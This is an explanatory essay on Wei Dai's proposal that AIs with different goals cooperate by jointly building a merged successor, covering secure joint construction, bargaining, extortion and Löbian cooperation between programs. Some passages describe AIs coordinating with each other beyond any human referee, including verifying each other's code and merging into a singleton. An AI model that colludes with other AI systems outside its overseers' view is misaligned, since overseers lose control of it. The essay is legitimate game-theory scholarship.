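# Wei Dai's proposal that transparent AIs cooperate by merging utility functions

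## Two AIs that could trade or merge

Wei Dai, a cryptographer best known for his 1998 digital cash proposal b-money, argued in 2008 and 2009 that advanced AIs with different goals could cooperate in a way that people and companies can't. Two AIs could together build a third AI, program it to pursue an agreed mix of their goals, hand it everything they own and shut down. Neither of the original AIs would then be around to break the agreement. Dai made this argument on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, and then on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI.

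The argument treats an AI as an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Because an action's results are usually uncertain, the agent ranks actions by expected utility, the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of raw material, and each AI's utility is the number of units it gets. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the other 80 to the winner, and each AI has an even chance of winning. Fighting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 80 = 40 for each AI, while an even split gives each 50, so both prefer the split. But either may still fight if it expects the other to break the deal.

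Game theorists study this kind of trouble with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice. In a version with small numbers, where player 1's payoff comes first, the outcomes look like this:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
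|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore defects, player 2 reasons the same way, and they get 1 each, although both would have gotten 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its strategy alone.

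People get out of such situations with contracts and courts, or because they expect to meet again. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out that applications of game theory often neglect another way out, which is what real agents know about each other from outside the game. They study the limiting case, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between algorithms that can read each other's source code. Dai began from the similar idea that an AI is a program, which another AI might be able to check before agreeing to anything.

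### Why companies trade and AIs might merge

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate for mutual gain. If they trade, they pay to bargain over terms and enforce contracts. They also miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. For example, a parts maker that hides its costs and a car maker that hides what it would pay may fail to agree on a price that would have suited both.

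The companies can instead merge, which removes some of the expense because a single firm has no contract with itself to enforce. But merging raises what economists call agency costs, which are the losses that arise because managers and employees have interests that differ from the owners', plus the cost of monitoring them. The owners can never stop monitoring, because a manager who served them well last year may still pad the budget this year.

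For two AIs, Dai argues, the costs of trading stay as they are and the agency costs of merging go away. By merging he means something like creating a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of the two utility functions, and then transferring all information and physical assets to it. With utility functions U₁ and U₂ and a weight w between 0 and 1, the new AI maximises

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂.

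Each original AI only has to verify once, during construction, that the new AI will try to maximise the agreed function. The builders choose the new AI's aim and can inspect it before switching the machine on, whereas an employee arrives with her own aims and the owners see only her conduct. Dai adds that verifying the new AI seems much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

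Dai compares the two options informally and does not quantify their disadvantages. Merging still requires bargaining, because the two AIs have to agree on w and, if their beliefs differ, on what the new AI should believe. But they bargain only once, while traders bargain over every deal, and afterwards one machine holds all the information, so no deal fails because one side kept a secret. Dai leaves out that a mistake does more damage in a merger. A trader who misjudges a partner loses one shipment and can stop trading, but an AI that misreads its successor's code loses everything and cannot try again. Merging therefore depends heavily on a single check, which assumes that an inspector can find the AI's goal in its code. That is far from obvious for a system that got its goals through training.

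Dai extends the argument from two AIs to whole societies. If two AIs gain by merging, the resulting AI and a third one can gain in the same way, and so on. It may be, he writes, that any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rival, which then maximises a weighted average of all the original utility functions. This requires each merger to be worthwhile for every AI involved. An AI that doubts the check, or does well enough by trading, has reason to stay out, so Dai's "may" seems appropriate.

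He also considers minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree that each member will rewrite itself to maximise one common utility function. If every member does so, the effect is the same as a merger, except that many separate minds pursue the goal. Since they don't build a new machine, each member must check that the existing minds have changed as promised, which Dai thinks is hard. He suggests using a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement. Large groups can then form, and groups of groups, with outsiders as referees. Dai calls the process "voluntary borgification", after the collective mind in *Star Trek*, and notes that it may stall when only two groups are left, because no third party remains to referee their union.

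Dai raises one doubt about his own premises. He had argued earlier that intelligence is not the same as optimisation, and an agent that does more than maximise a function has no utility function to include in the average. Some of its goals, such as answering philosophical questions, are not a matter of maximising a function. He replies that an intelligence might satisfy those goals first, after which its work on the remaining ones does look like optimisation. This saves the argument but delays the merger, possibly for a long time, because an AI still working out what it ought to want would be rash to fix its utility function in a joint successor.

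### How two AIs could build a machine they both trust

All of this depends on each AI being able to check the other's source code, and in 2008 it was unclear how an AI could prove what code it was running. An AI can send another AI a file and claim that it is its source code, but the recipient can't tell from studying the file whether the sender is actually running it. Inspecting the sender's hardware is only of limited help, because whoever built the hardware may have hidden a different program in it.

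Tim Freeman, another participant in the SL4 discussions, proposed a procedure that doesn't involve inspecting the old machine. Suppose AI A wants to prove to AI B that it runs source code S.

1. A and B set up a manufacturing process that both of them can monitor.
2. The process turns out a new machine, A′, and both AIs observe that A′ runs S.
3. A hands all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

B now knows the new machine's code because it watched the machine being built. A's old code no longer matters. If B wants in turn to prove what code it runs, it goes through the same steps and becomes B′.

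In his LessWrong post of 31 July 2009, Dai modified Freeman's procedure so that the code S is a program both AIs have agreed on, and B also shuts down and hands its resources to A′. A single joint machine therefore replaces both AIs, whereas Freeman's procedure replaces one AI with a copy whose code is known. Dai described the full sequence in the discussion. AI 1 proposes a decision algorithm for the joint machine, AI 2 makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree. They then build the machine together, each watching to make sure that it implements the algorithm, and finally both transfer everything to it and shut down. Dai had found no standard name for the technique and called it secure joint construction. He explained it to a sceptical reader by comparing it to two people who program a robot together, sign their assets over to it and die.

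The proposal is attractive because the two AIs need no referee. Each inspects on its own behalf, which removes the obstacle that stopped the last two groups of self-modifying minds. Secure joint construction is a tool for enforcement, which means making sure that an agreement is kept. When a commenter complained that it did nothing to make bargaining over which agreement to adopt easier, Dai agreed and said that he was trying to eliminate courts.

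Another commenter pointed out that once the joint machine is ready, one AI has to transfer its resources first, and the other may then keep its own. Dai proposed programming the joint machine to handle this case. If only one AI transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted on its own. It carries out the cooperative plan only when both have transferred. Compared with having no deal, then, neither AI loses by going first or gains by holding back. The commenters also discussed transferring resources gradually and in plain view, but some things, such as an AI's privileges and obligations towards outsiders, cannot be transferred in parts.

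Dai's answer works if the joint machine can tell whether a transfer is complete. Watching the construction of A′ does not show whether B has held back factories, bank accounts or spare computers. B could hand over nine factories, hide a tenth along with a second copy of itself, and still be treated as a full partner. The same commenter had pointed out that the parties need some way to observe that authority has passed for good, and had mentioned the cost of rebuilding and the distances that might separate two AIs. Dai conceded that he was assuming the technology would exist. He also assumed that the AIs do not mind ceasing to exist. This is reasonable for an agent that cares only about outcomes in the world, since its successor will pursue those outcomes with more resources. An agent that puts a high value on its own survival would want better terms or refuse.

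### The construction-service game

During the 2009 exchange, the LessWrong user cousin_it asked Dai for a tournament that someone could program that same day, with two small programs that did what Dai meant. He was afraid of mistakes that are hard to notice in informal discussion. Dai answered with a game built around an imaginary construction service.

Each player submits a string of text to the service. The service builds one machine for each distinct string and runs the string as that machine's program, so players who submit identical strings share a machine. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to its machine. If it does, the machine makes the player's move from then on. The machines and any players who kept their resources then play a base game, which Dai took to be the Prisoner's Dilemma.

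Dai proposes that both players submit the same program and transfer to it. The program cooperates if both players have transferred and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the table above, each player gets 2. To test whether this is a Nash equilibrium, we can keep player 1 on the plan and check each of player 2's alternatives.

| What player 2 does | What the common program plays for player 1 | The most player 2 can get |
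|---|---|---|
| Submits the common program and transfers | Cooperate | 2 |
| Submits the common program but keeps its move | Defect | 1 |
| Submits a different program and transfers to it | Defect | 1 |
| Submits a different program and keeps its move | Defect | 1 |

In each of the last three rows, player 1's side defects, so player 2 does best by defecting too, for a payoff of 1. Player 2 could get 3 only by defecting while player 1 cooperates, which cannot happen because the common program cooperates only when it makes both moves. Deviating yields at most 1 instead of 2, so neither player deviates.

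This game has more than one Nash equilibrium, although Dai wrote of "the" Nash equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the players refuse to merge. Both submit any strings they like, keep their moves and defect, and each gets 1. Player 2 cannot improve on that, since player 1 will defect whatever program player 2 submits and wherever player 2 sends its move. The construction service therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

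The merging equilibrium is more attractive, though, because an AI choosing between these two plans risks nothing by trying to merge. A player that submits the common program and transfers still gets 1 if the other player refuses, because its machine detects the refusal and defects. If the other player also merges, the first player gets 2 instead of the 1 it would have got by refusing.

Each player does have to know exactly which program to submit, because the service compares strings. If one player's text has a stray space, the service builds two machines, each controls one player's move, and both defect. The players could also settle on a program other than Dai's. For example, a program could defect if anyone stays out and flip a fair coin if everyone has transferred, cooperating for both players on heads but defecting for player 1 and cooperating for player 2 on tails. Player 1's expected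 payoff is then (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, and player 2's is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Player 2 could get no more than 1 by leaving, so this unequal arrangement is also an equilibrium. The game provides enforcement, but the players still have to bargain over the program's text.

Dai's model also assumes the secure joint construction that Freeman's procedure was meant to provide. The service builds honestly, never swaps a program, and lets each machine know for certain who has transferred. It is in effect a trusted third party built into the rules of the game. The model therefore shows what follows if secure joint construction works, but it doesn't address the engineering question of whether two suspicious AIs could monitor a factory well enough.

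### Dates and authorship

Dai developed the proposal over about a year. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists three relevant threads that he started on SL4 in 2008: "prove your source code" on 14 July, "trade or merge?" on 16 July and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers" on 7 September. His LessWrong post of 31 July 2009, "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation", summarised and extended his side of a conversation with cousin_it. In the post, he credited Freeman with the procedure for proving source code. Dai himself added the idea that two AIs could merge into one by the same means.

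Cousin_it wrote "AI Cooperation in Practice" in 2010, though readers often credit Dai with that post too. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* does not list it among Dai's posts of that year. The mistake is easy to make because the titles are similar and the two men had worked closely on the problem. In the 2010 post, programs cooperate without merging, after finding a mathematical proof about what they will do.

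Dai's SL4 post of September 2008, "trade or merge?", deals more directly with the merger. In a closing parenthesis for "nit-picking decision theorists", he specifies that the new AI should maximise expected utility under a linear combination of the individual utility functions and a linear combination of the individual priors (the probabilities each agent assigns before it sees the evidence). Less than eight weeks later, he wrote about a conflict between Bayesian rationality and voluntary mergers.

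## Two AIs whose goals or beliefs conflict

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave two counterexamples to his own proposal. In each, two AIs want to merge, but no merged AI that maximises expected utility is acceptable to both. By "Bayesian rationality" he meant the standard theory, in which an agent has one prior, updates it on the evidence and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The AIs have conflicting goals in one example and conflicting beliefs in the other.

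### Paperclips or staples

One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and the other wants staples. Each gets 1 util (a unit of utility) if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed. Both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each, so both have a reason to look for a deal.

Suppose a joint machine would have a 0.52 chance of success if it went for paperclips and a 0.50 chance if it went for staples. With equal weights, paperclips score 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 and staples score 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, so the machine makes only paperclips. The staple AI can work out beforehand that it would get nothing from the merger, so it refuses, even if its alternative is a war that gives it only a 0.10 chance of reaching its goal.

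A fair coin flip would suit both AIs, since it gives the paperclip AI 0.26 and the staple AI 0.25. The joint machine, however, would not flip it. If the machine chooses paperclips with probability q, its expected utility is 0.26q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.01q, which is highest when q is 1, so it always chooses paperclips. The same problem arises with other numbers, because an expected utility is an average, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore rank a coin flip level with both pure options, but never above both.

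The AIs could try to tune the weights until the two options tie. A weight of about 0.49 on paperclips and 0.51 on staples gives both options a score of about 0.255. The machine is then indifferent, so it may flip a coin or make paperclips without flipping. The tie is also fragile. If a discovery raises the chance of success with staples from 0.50 to 0.51, staples score 0.26 and the machine makes staples for certain. If the AIs could forecast very accurately how likely such discoveries were, they could allow for them in the weights, and the discoveries would then randomize the choice in place of the coin.

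Cousin_it later suggested an easier repair, which is to flip the coin before building the machine. The AIs bargain over a probability distribution over weights, draw one set of weights from it and give the joint machine that set. The machine is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and each AI has had its agreed chance. Dai accepted that such a procedure works technically, but he found it unsatisfying because the AIs choose the lottery themselves and the resulting machine doesn't have their joint preferences. This objection matters to someone who wants a theory of group rationality, but much less to a staple AI that wants a 50% chance of staples.

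### The case for a weighted sum

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, defended the weighted sum in *If you don't know the name of the game* (2010). He imagines two people who are about to bargain but don't yet know over what. They will have a few euros to share, and one of them, with equal odds for each, will also have the option of taking an aircraft carrier, which would leave the other with nothing.

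Suppose they wait for the draw and then apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. The person with the option gets a half chance of the carrier, and the other gets a half chance of €3. Before the draw, each has a quarter chance of the carrier and an expected 75 cents. They could instead agree in advance that whoever gets the option takes the carrier. Each then has a half chance of the carrier, which is better for both.

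An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Armstrong proved that a rule is efficient from the standpoint before the draw if it maximises

U₁ + µU₂

in every game that might come up, where µ is a fixed positive number. If some other rule gave both parties more in expectation, it would also give a higher expected value of this sum. But that expected value is an average over the possible games, and the original rule already reaches the maximum in each of them.

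He also proved the converse, that every efficient rule maximises such a sum for some µ, if we include the extremes where one party has zero weight. Because the parties can randomise, the pairs of expected utilities they can achieve form a convex region, and an efficient pair lies on its edge. A straight line touches the region at that point without cutting through it, and its slope gives µ.

Sometimes several outcomes tie for the highest sum. If two people split €10, value every euro equally and set µ to 1, all splits have the same sum, so Armstrong adds a tie-breaker. In the paperclip case, this could be a coin flip written into the joint machine's program, which the machine would then have to carry out. But a tie-breaker only applies to an exact tie, and new information can still remove the tie.

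In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 LessWrong post that restated Armstrong's result, Dai objected that efficiency doesn't require a fixed weighted sum. A bargaining rule can pick an efficient outcome from any set of options, and we can always find weights that fit its choice afterwards. But those weights change with the options, so no single weighted sum reproduces the rule. Another participant replied that one set of weights is enough if we start with a prior over the sets of options that might come up. Dai answered that the weights then depend on the prior. He also asked why anyone would run a bargaining rule, derive weights from its answer and build a maximiser with those weights, when a machine could apply the rule directly.

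I think both are right about different things, and for a merger Armstrong's result is the more useful of the two.

The two AIs make a single, permanent agreement at the start, so the sum of utility functions they choose then can guide all their later decisions. But the theorem also assumes that they assign the same probabilities to events.

### Two guesses at a safe

In Dai's other counterexample, the AIs disagree about the odds. They find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they may try to open it the next day, at $1 a try. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because their priors differ.

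Alone, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils from a guess that costs 2, so each plans to guess. A merged AI that averaged their priors would give each combination a probability of 0.45. It would expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils from either guess, which is less than the guess costs, so it would keep the money. The AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

It is less clear whether the machine's caution is a mistake. At most one of the combinations opens the safe, so the two guesses together use up 4 utils and return at most 3. Anyone with a single consistent set of beliefs expects the pair to lose, and each AI thinks the loss will fall on the other. Still, the AIs will merge voluntarily only if the merger looks worthwhile under their own beliefs, and each expects this one to leave it 0.7 utils worse off.

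The mathematician Andrew Critch later worked out what an efficient deal looks like in such cases. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. They choose its policy, a complete plan for what to do after every possible series of observations, and each player judges the policy by its own beliefs. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto efficient only if, after observations o, the machine chooses the action that maximises

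w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂].

The players agreed on the weights w₁ and w₂ at the start. P₁(o) is the probability of the machine's observations under player 1's beliefs, given the machine's actions. E₁[U₁] is player 1's expected utility under player 1's beliefs. The machine therefore uses each player's beliefs to judge that player's interests, and never averages the two sets of beliefs. It gives more influence to the player who predicted the observations better.

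The proof uses an imaginary coin, weighted w₁ to w₂. If it lands heads, the world works as player 1 believes and the machine should serve player 1, and tails does the same for player 2. The efficient policies are those that are best for a single agent who can't see how the coin fell. This agent treats its observations as evidence about the coin, so the players' influence shifts just as probabilities do in Bayesian updating.

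Critch illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide it, and each gets 0 utils from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 utils, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that gives fixed weights to their utilities can't follow this policy, and with equal weights it always halves the cake. Under Critch's rule, the weights start out equal, but seeing a red cake shifts them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while halving it scores 20.

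Alice and Bob have, in effect, made a bet. The same approach makes the merger work in the safe example. The joint machine can spend a dollar on each combination and credit the contents to whichever AI guessed right, and each AI again expects 2.7 utils. Whoever loses such a bet will want to back out, so the players need a machine that neither can change afterwards. Secure joint construction would give them one.

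Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) contrasts the result with a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under which an efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities. Harsanyi's theorem applies when the parties share a prior, in which case P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the weights never change. Dai's original formula, which averages the utility functions and the priors separately, can therefore waste gains only when the AIs' beliefs differ.

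Critch's result is limited by his assumption that the players know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, Alice should want his information, and she might give up some control of the machine to get it. The players may also lie about their beliefs or goals to get a better deal. Efficiency alone doesn't make a deal acceptable, because a machine that serves only one player is also efficient.

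Dai suggested in 2019 that the problem might not arise for AIs that use updateless decision theory, which he had proposed himself. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best by its prior and follows it without revising its probabilities. Dai expected AIs to adopt decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents using the procedure can merge into a third that also uses it. He suspected that updateless decision theory already has this property, leaving aside uncertainty about the results of unfinished computations, but he gave no proof and said he hadn't thought about it much. The idea is plausible, since Critch's players also choose a whole policy in advance.

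### Who gets how much

Every fix so far leaves the AIs with something to negotiate, whether w, µ or the odds of a coin. Armstrong concedes that choosing µ is itself a bargaining problem, and that if the AIs use a second weighted sum to settle it, they then have to bargain over the weights in that sum.

Dai deliberately set aside the question of how the AIs would reach an agreement, because in 2009 he wanted to eliminate "courts, not bargaining". When a commenter asked how there could be agreements without a solution to bargaining, Dai replied that he was assuming the AIs had some way to reach them so that he could focus on enforcement. He then asked whether knowing each other's source code might also help the AIs bargain.

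He defended this choice of priorities ten years later with an example about war. Suppose country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B is better off refusing the die. Better enforcement would prevent this war even if neither country became better at bargaining.

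Enforcement doesn't tell the AIs which deal to enforce, however. The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. In the paperclip example, let q again be the probability that the machine goes for paperclips. If each AI would get 0.10 from a war, the Nash solution maximises

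(0.52q − 0.10)(0.50(1 − q) − 0.10).

The product is zero at q ≈ 0.19, where the paperclip AI gains nothing, and at q = 0.80, where the staple AI gains nothing. It is largest halfway between them, at q ≈ 0.50. The next table shows how the deal changes with the disagreement point.

| Paperclip AI's utility from war | Staple AI's utility from war | q | Paperclip AI's utility from the deal | Staple AI's utility from the deal |
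|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The paperclip AI gets a better deal in the merger if it improves its own prospects in a war or worsens the staple AI's, even if the two never fight. Both AIs therefore have a reason to spend resources on weapons before they negotiate, and that spending could use up much of what the merger was meant to save.

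In a 2009 post on cooperative game theory, Dai described a different way of dividing gains, the Shapley value. It adds the parties to the group one at a time, credits each with the amount it adds, and averages over all possible orders. His example was a civilisation whose capacity for useful activity grows with the square of the matter it pools in a black hole. If Alice has a mass of 3 and Bob a mass of 2, together they produce 25. When Alice comes first, she adds 9 and Bob adds 16. When Bob comes first, he adds 4 and Alice adds 21. Averaging the two orders gives Alice a share of 15 and Bob a share of 10.

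These shares happen to be proportional to the masses, but they wouldn't be if the formula used a cube instead of a square, which troubled Dai. Two owners could then raise their combined share, at a third owner's expense, by transferring matter between themselves beforehand. The Shapley value also requires a shared good to divide and a definite value for what each party would produce alone. The paperclip and staple AIs have no common unit of value, and what either can achieve alone depends on whether the other attacks it.

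In January 2010, Dai considered how to program an AI to serve a group of people and proposed changing the disagreement point. He suggested creating one AI for each person, with that person's utility function, and setting a future date on which a random draw would make one of the AIs ruler of the universe. Until then the AIs would negotiate, with help enforcing their agreements. If they failed to agree, each would still have an equal chance of ruling. Dai noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had mentioned a very similar idea before him.

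In the paperclips and staples example, the random draw gives the AIs 0.26 and 0.25 if they disagree, so building weapons gains them nothing. To guard against an AI that threatens to cause something terrible, Dai suggested that each AI's utility function count no outcome as worse than the draw, so that such threats would have no effect. Commenters objected that a person who wants 6 units of something could program an AI to want 12 and then trade the excess for concessions, and that powerful people would be unlikely to accept an equal draw. Dai thought the draw could use other odds if equal ones proved impractical. The scheme also depends on a supervisor to hold the draw and keep the AIs from fighting in the meantime, but two AIs with their own armies have no such supervisor.

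### Extortion

About a decade after Dai's first posts, cousin_it wrote that enforcement was easy enough for AIs, but that he and others had tried and failed many times to find a fair way to choose among efficient outcomes. He thought the hardest part was "nailing down the difference between bargaining and extortion". The table above illustrates this difficulty, because the Nash solution uses the same number whether the paperclip AI expects 0.20 from a war because it has more factories or because it has built a weapon whose only use is to frighten the staple AI.

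An AI could refuse to give in to extortion, but it would need a way to recognise extortion, and the other side may disagree about what counts. Reliable commitments can also make conflict worse. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done, and then neither successor can back down. Each AI could promise to give way if the demands are incompatible, but it may fear that the other will exploit the promise by demanding more.

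The agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs might agree to bargain as they would have anyway, but to settle any breakdown by simulating the war and honouring the result. If each would win half the time, the paperclip and staple AIs would get 0.26 and 0.25 from the simulation, compared with 0.10 each from a real war that destroys most of what they are fighting over.

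Surrogate goals are another example. The staple AI could build a successor that also cares about something the staple AI considers worthless, such as keeping a certain rock intact. An extortionist can then threaten the rock instead of the staple factories and expect the same concessions. If the extortionist carries out its threat, the staple AI loses only the rock. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models, aiming to make them respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The extortionist has no reason to switch targets unless it believes the agent will respond that way.

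The AIs can use either method without agreeing on what is fair. This is an advantage over the Nash solution, but it leaves cousin_it's question open. A successful extortionist still gets its concessions, and the methods reduce only the damage from failed threats.

The AIs also need a reason to take part. If the arrangement makes a breakdown less harmful, an AI may demand more, and its partner may refuse to join for fear of this. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests requiring each AI to make the same demands it would have made if the other hadn't joined. The AIs might also insist on different improvements, which would bring back the bargaining problem in a new form.

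*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé et al., 2024) shows that agents who each pursue only their own utility can still avoid the worst outcomes. For instance, if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they avoid annihilation. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently of each other and that their commitments are perfectly credible. Two AIs that could watch each other build a joint machine might satisfy the credibility assumption. But if one AI can pressure the other by announcing its commitment first, their commitments are not independent.

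## Two programs that read each other's code

Dai offered the merger in 2009 as an alternative to an approach that Yudkowsky had suggested and other LessWrong users were exploring. That approach assumes that AIs have common knowledge of each other's source code, meaning that each AI knows the other's code, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. The AIs stay separate and keep their resources, but each can try to work out what the other will do. Dai conjectured that any cooperation possible under either approach is also possible under the other.

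His informal reason was that AIs that knew each other's code would probably all switch to the same decision algorithm, which would in effect make them one machine spread over several places. Dai found a single machine easier to reason about. A distributed machine has to tell friend from foe and keep its parts in agreement, but he was content to leave those problems to the AIs.

Two AIs might read each other's code and still keep their own, different algorithms. We can't tell from Dai's reasoning how well they could cooperate in that case. In the comments, Benja Fallenstein and cousin_it looked for a proof that didn't depend on what the AIs would probably do.

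### Swapping code or building a joint machine

Fallenstein described two games, both based on an ordinary two-player game G such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In G_S (S for source swapping), each player submits a program. The program receives the other player's program as input, always halts, and outputs a strategy for G.

In G_M (M for merging), each player submits a fallback strategy for itself and a joint plan that gives strategies for both players. If the two plans match, both players follow the plan. Otherwise, each plays its fallback.

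Fallenstein could turn any equilibrium of G_M into an equilibrium of G_S with the same payoffs, but couldn't prove the reverse. Cousin_it proved it using each player's guaranteed minimum, the highest payoff a player can secure whatever the other does. No equilibrium of either game gives a player less than this, because the player would switch to the strategy that secures it. Both games also have an equilibrium for every outcome that gives both players at least their minimum. In G_M, both players submit the plan for that outcome, and each chooses a fallback that holds the other to its minimum, however much this lowers its own payoff. In G_S, both submit a program that follows the plan if the other program is identical and otherwise holds the other player to its minimum.

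In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation, which pays each player 2, and mutual defection are therefore possible in both games, but an outcome that pays one player 0 and the other 3 is possible in neither.

The argument requires players who can randomise. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Without randomising, player 1 can guarantee only −1 if it chooses before seeing the other coin, but +1 if it chooses after, so it is unclear which number is its minimum. If both players can flip their coins, both numbers become 0, and the minimax theorem shows that, with randomising, the two numbers are always equal in two-player games.

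The games also differ when players randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared coin could decide which player defects while the other cooperates, giving each an expected payoff of 1.5. Two separate coins can't do this, because sometimes both players would cooperate or both would defect. Fallenstein found that players who swap code can make a shared coin from two private ones. They submit the same program, each with a 0 or a 1 picked at random, and the program adds the two numbers. If the sum is even, player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, and if it is odd, they do the opposite. As long as one player picks at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the other picks, so neither player can bias the result alone.

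G_M as first written had no shared source of randomness. The fix was to let the joint plan include a lottery over joint outcomes, and Dai saw no reason why a joint machine couldn't run one. As cousin_it proved, the two games then allow the same outcomes: any lottery over joint outcomes that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum on average.

Dai noticed that Fallenstein's coin works only if the players submit simultaneously. If player 2 can see player 1's number first, it can pick a number that makes the sum come out in its own favour. To prevent this, the players would need a cryptographic method of generating a common random number, such as one where each commits to a number in scrambled form before either reveals theirs. Once both players have finished building a joint machine, the machine can flip the coin itself.

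So Dai was right about which outcomes are possible for two players who know each other's payoffs. But the proof doesn't cover private information, and in 2008 Dai had listed pooling information as one of the advantages of merging.

### Finding a proof of cooperation

Each program in cousin_it's proof cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. (It can refer to its own text using a standard programming trick called a quine.) As in Dai's construction-service game, even a difference as small as an extra comment makes both players defect, so two AIs with separate origins would have to agree on a common text first.

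In "AI Cooperation in Practice" (2010), cousin_it asked whether very different programs could cooperate, such as a human-made AI and an "extraterrestrial crystalloid AI". Program A has its own code and B's. It checks every possible proof up to some enormous length for one that shows A and B return the same value. If it finds one, it returns 1, which means cooperate, and otherwise it returns 0. B does the same, perhaps with a different proof system and length limit. Cousin_it meant this to formalize Yudkowsky's strategy of cooperating if and only if he expects the other player to cooperate if and only if he does.

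Some readers expected the search to fail in a simpler version, where A looks for a proof that A itself returns 1. They thought A would have to determine its output before it could determine its output, and so on without end. Cousin_it's argument avoids this regress. Let P be the statement "A and B return the same value".

1. Suppose P has a proof that is short enough for both programs to find.
2. Then A finds it and returns 1, and so does B.
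3. A and B therefore return the same value, so P is true.

A formal proof system can derive these steps from the code of the two programs, so it can prove that *if* P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, any system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P itself. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

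The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which reads "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, and by combining the two it can prove P. We already know that if P is provable then P is true, so P is true. We have shown that if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. So we have proved S, and P follows. Cousin_it's proof used a piece of code called "box" in the role of S.

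A defects against a program that always defects. If A found a proof that the two programs return the same value, it would return 1 while its opponent returned 0, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system proves nothing false, so the search fails and A returns 0. The two programs then do return the same value, but A can't find a proof of this within its limit. A program that cooperated exactly when the two moves match would have no consistent move against this opponent, since cooperating would make the moves differ and defecting would make them match.

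Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short, and A stops searching at a fixed proof length. Readers asked whether the argument still holds when the statements include the limit, because a higher limit might make the proof longer too. A large limit takes few symbols to write (a billion takes ten digits), so the proof can grow much more slowly than the limit. Cousin_it later drafted a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but a reader pointed out that it depended on how efficiently proofs can be written in the proof system.

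Critch proved such a theorem in 2019 by assuming that the proof system meets several efficiency conditions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces these assumptions with a specific system and uses the proof checker Lean to verify the result. The project took about 159,000 lines of Lean, mostly written by language models. The theorem applies only once the length limit is large enough. Running the search remains impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues work out what the programs do by proving theorems about them.

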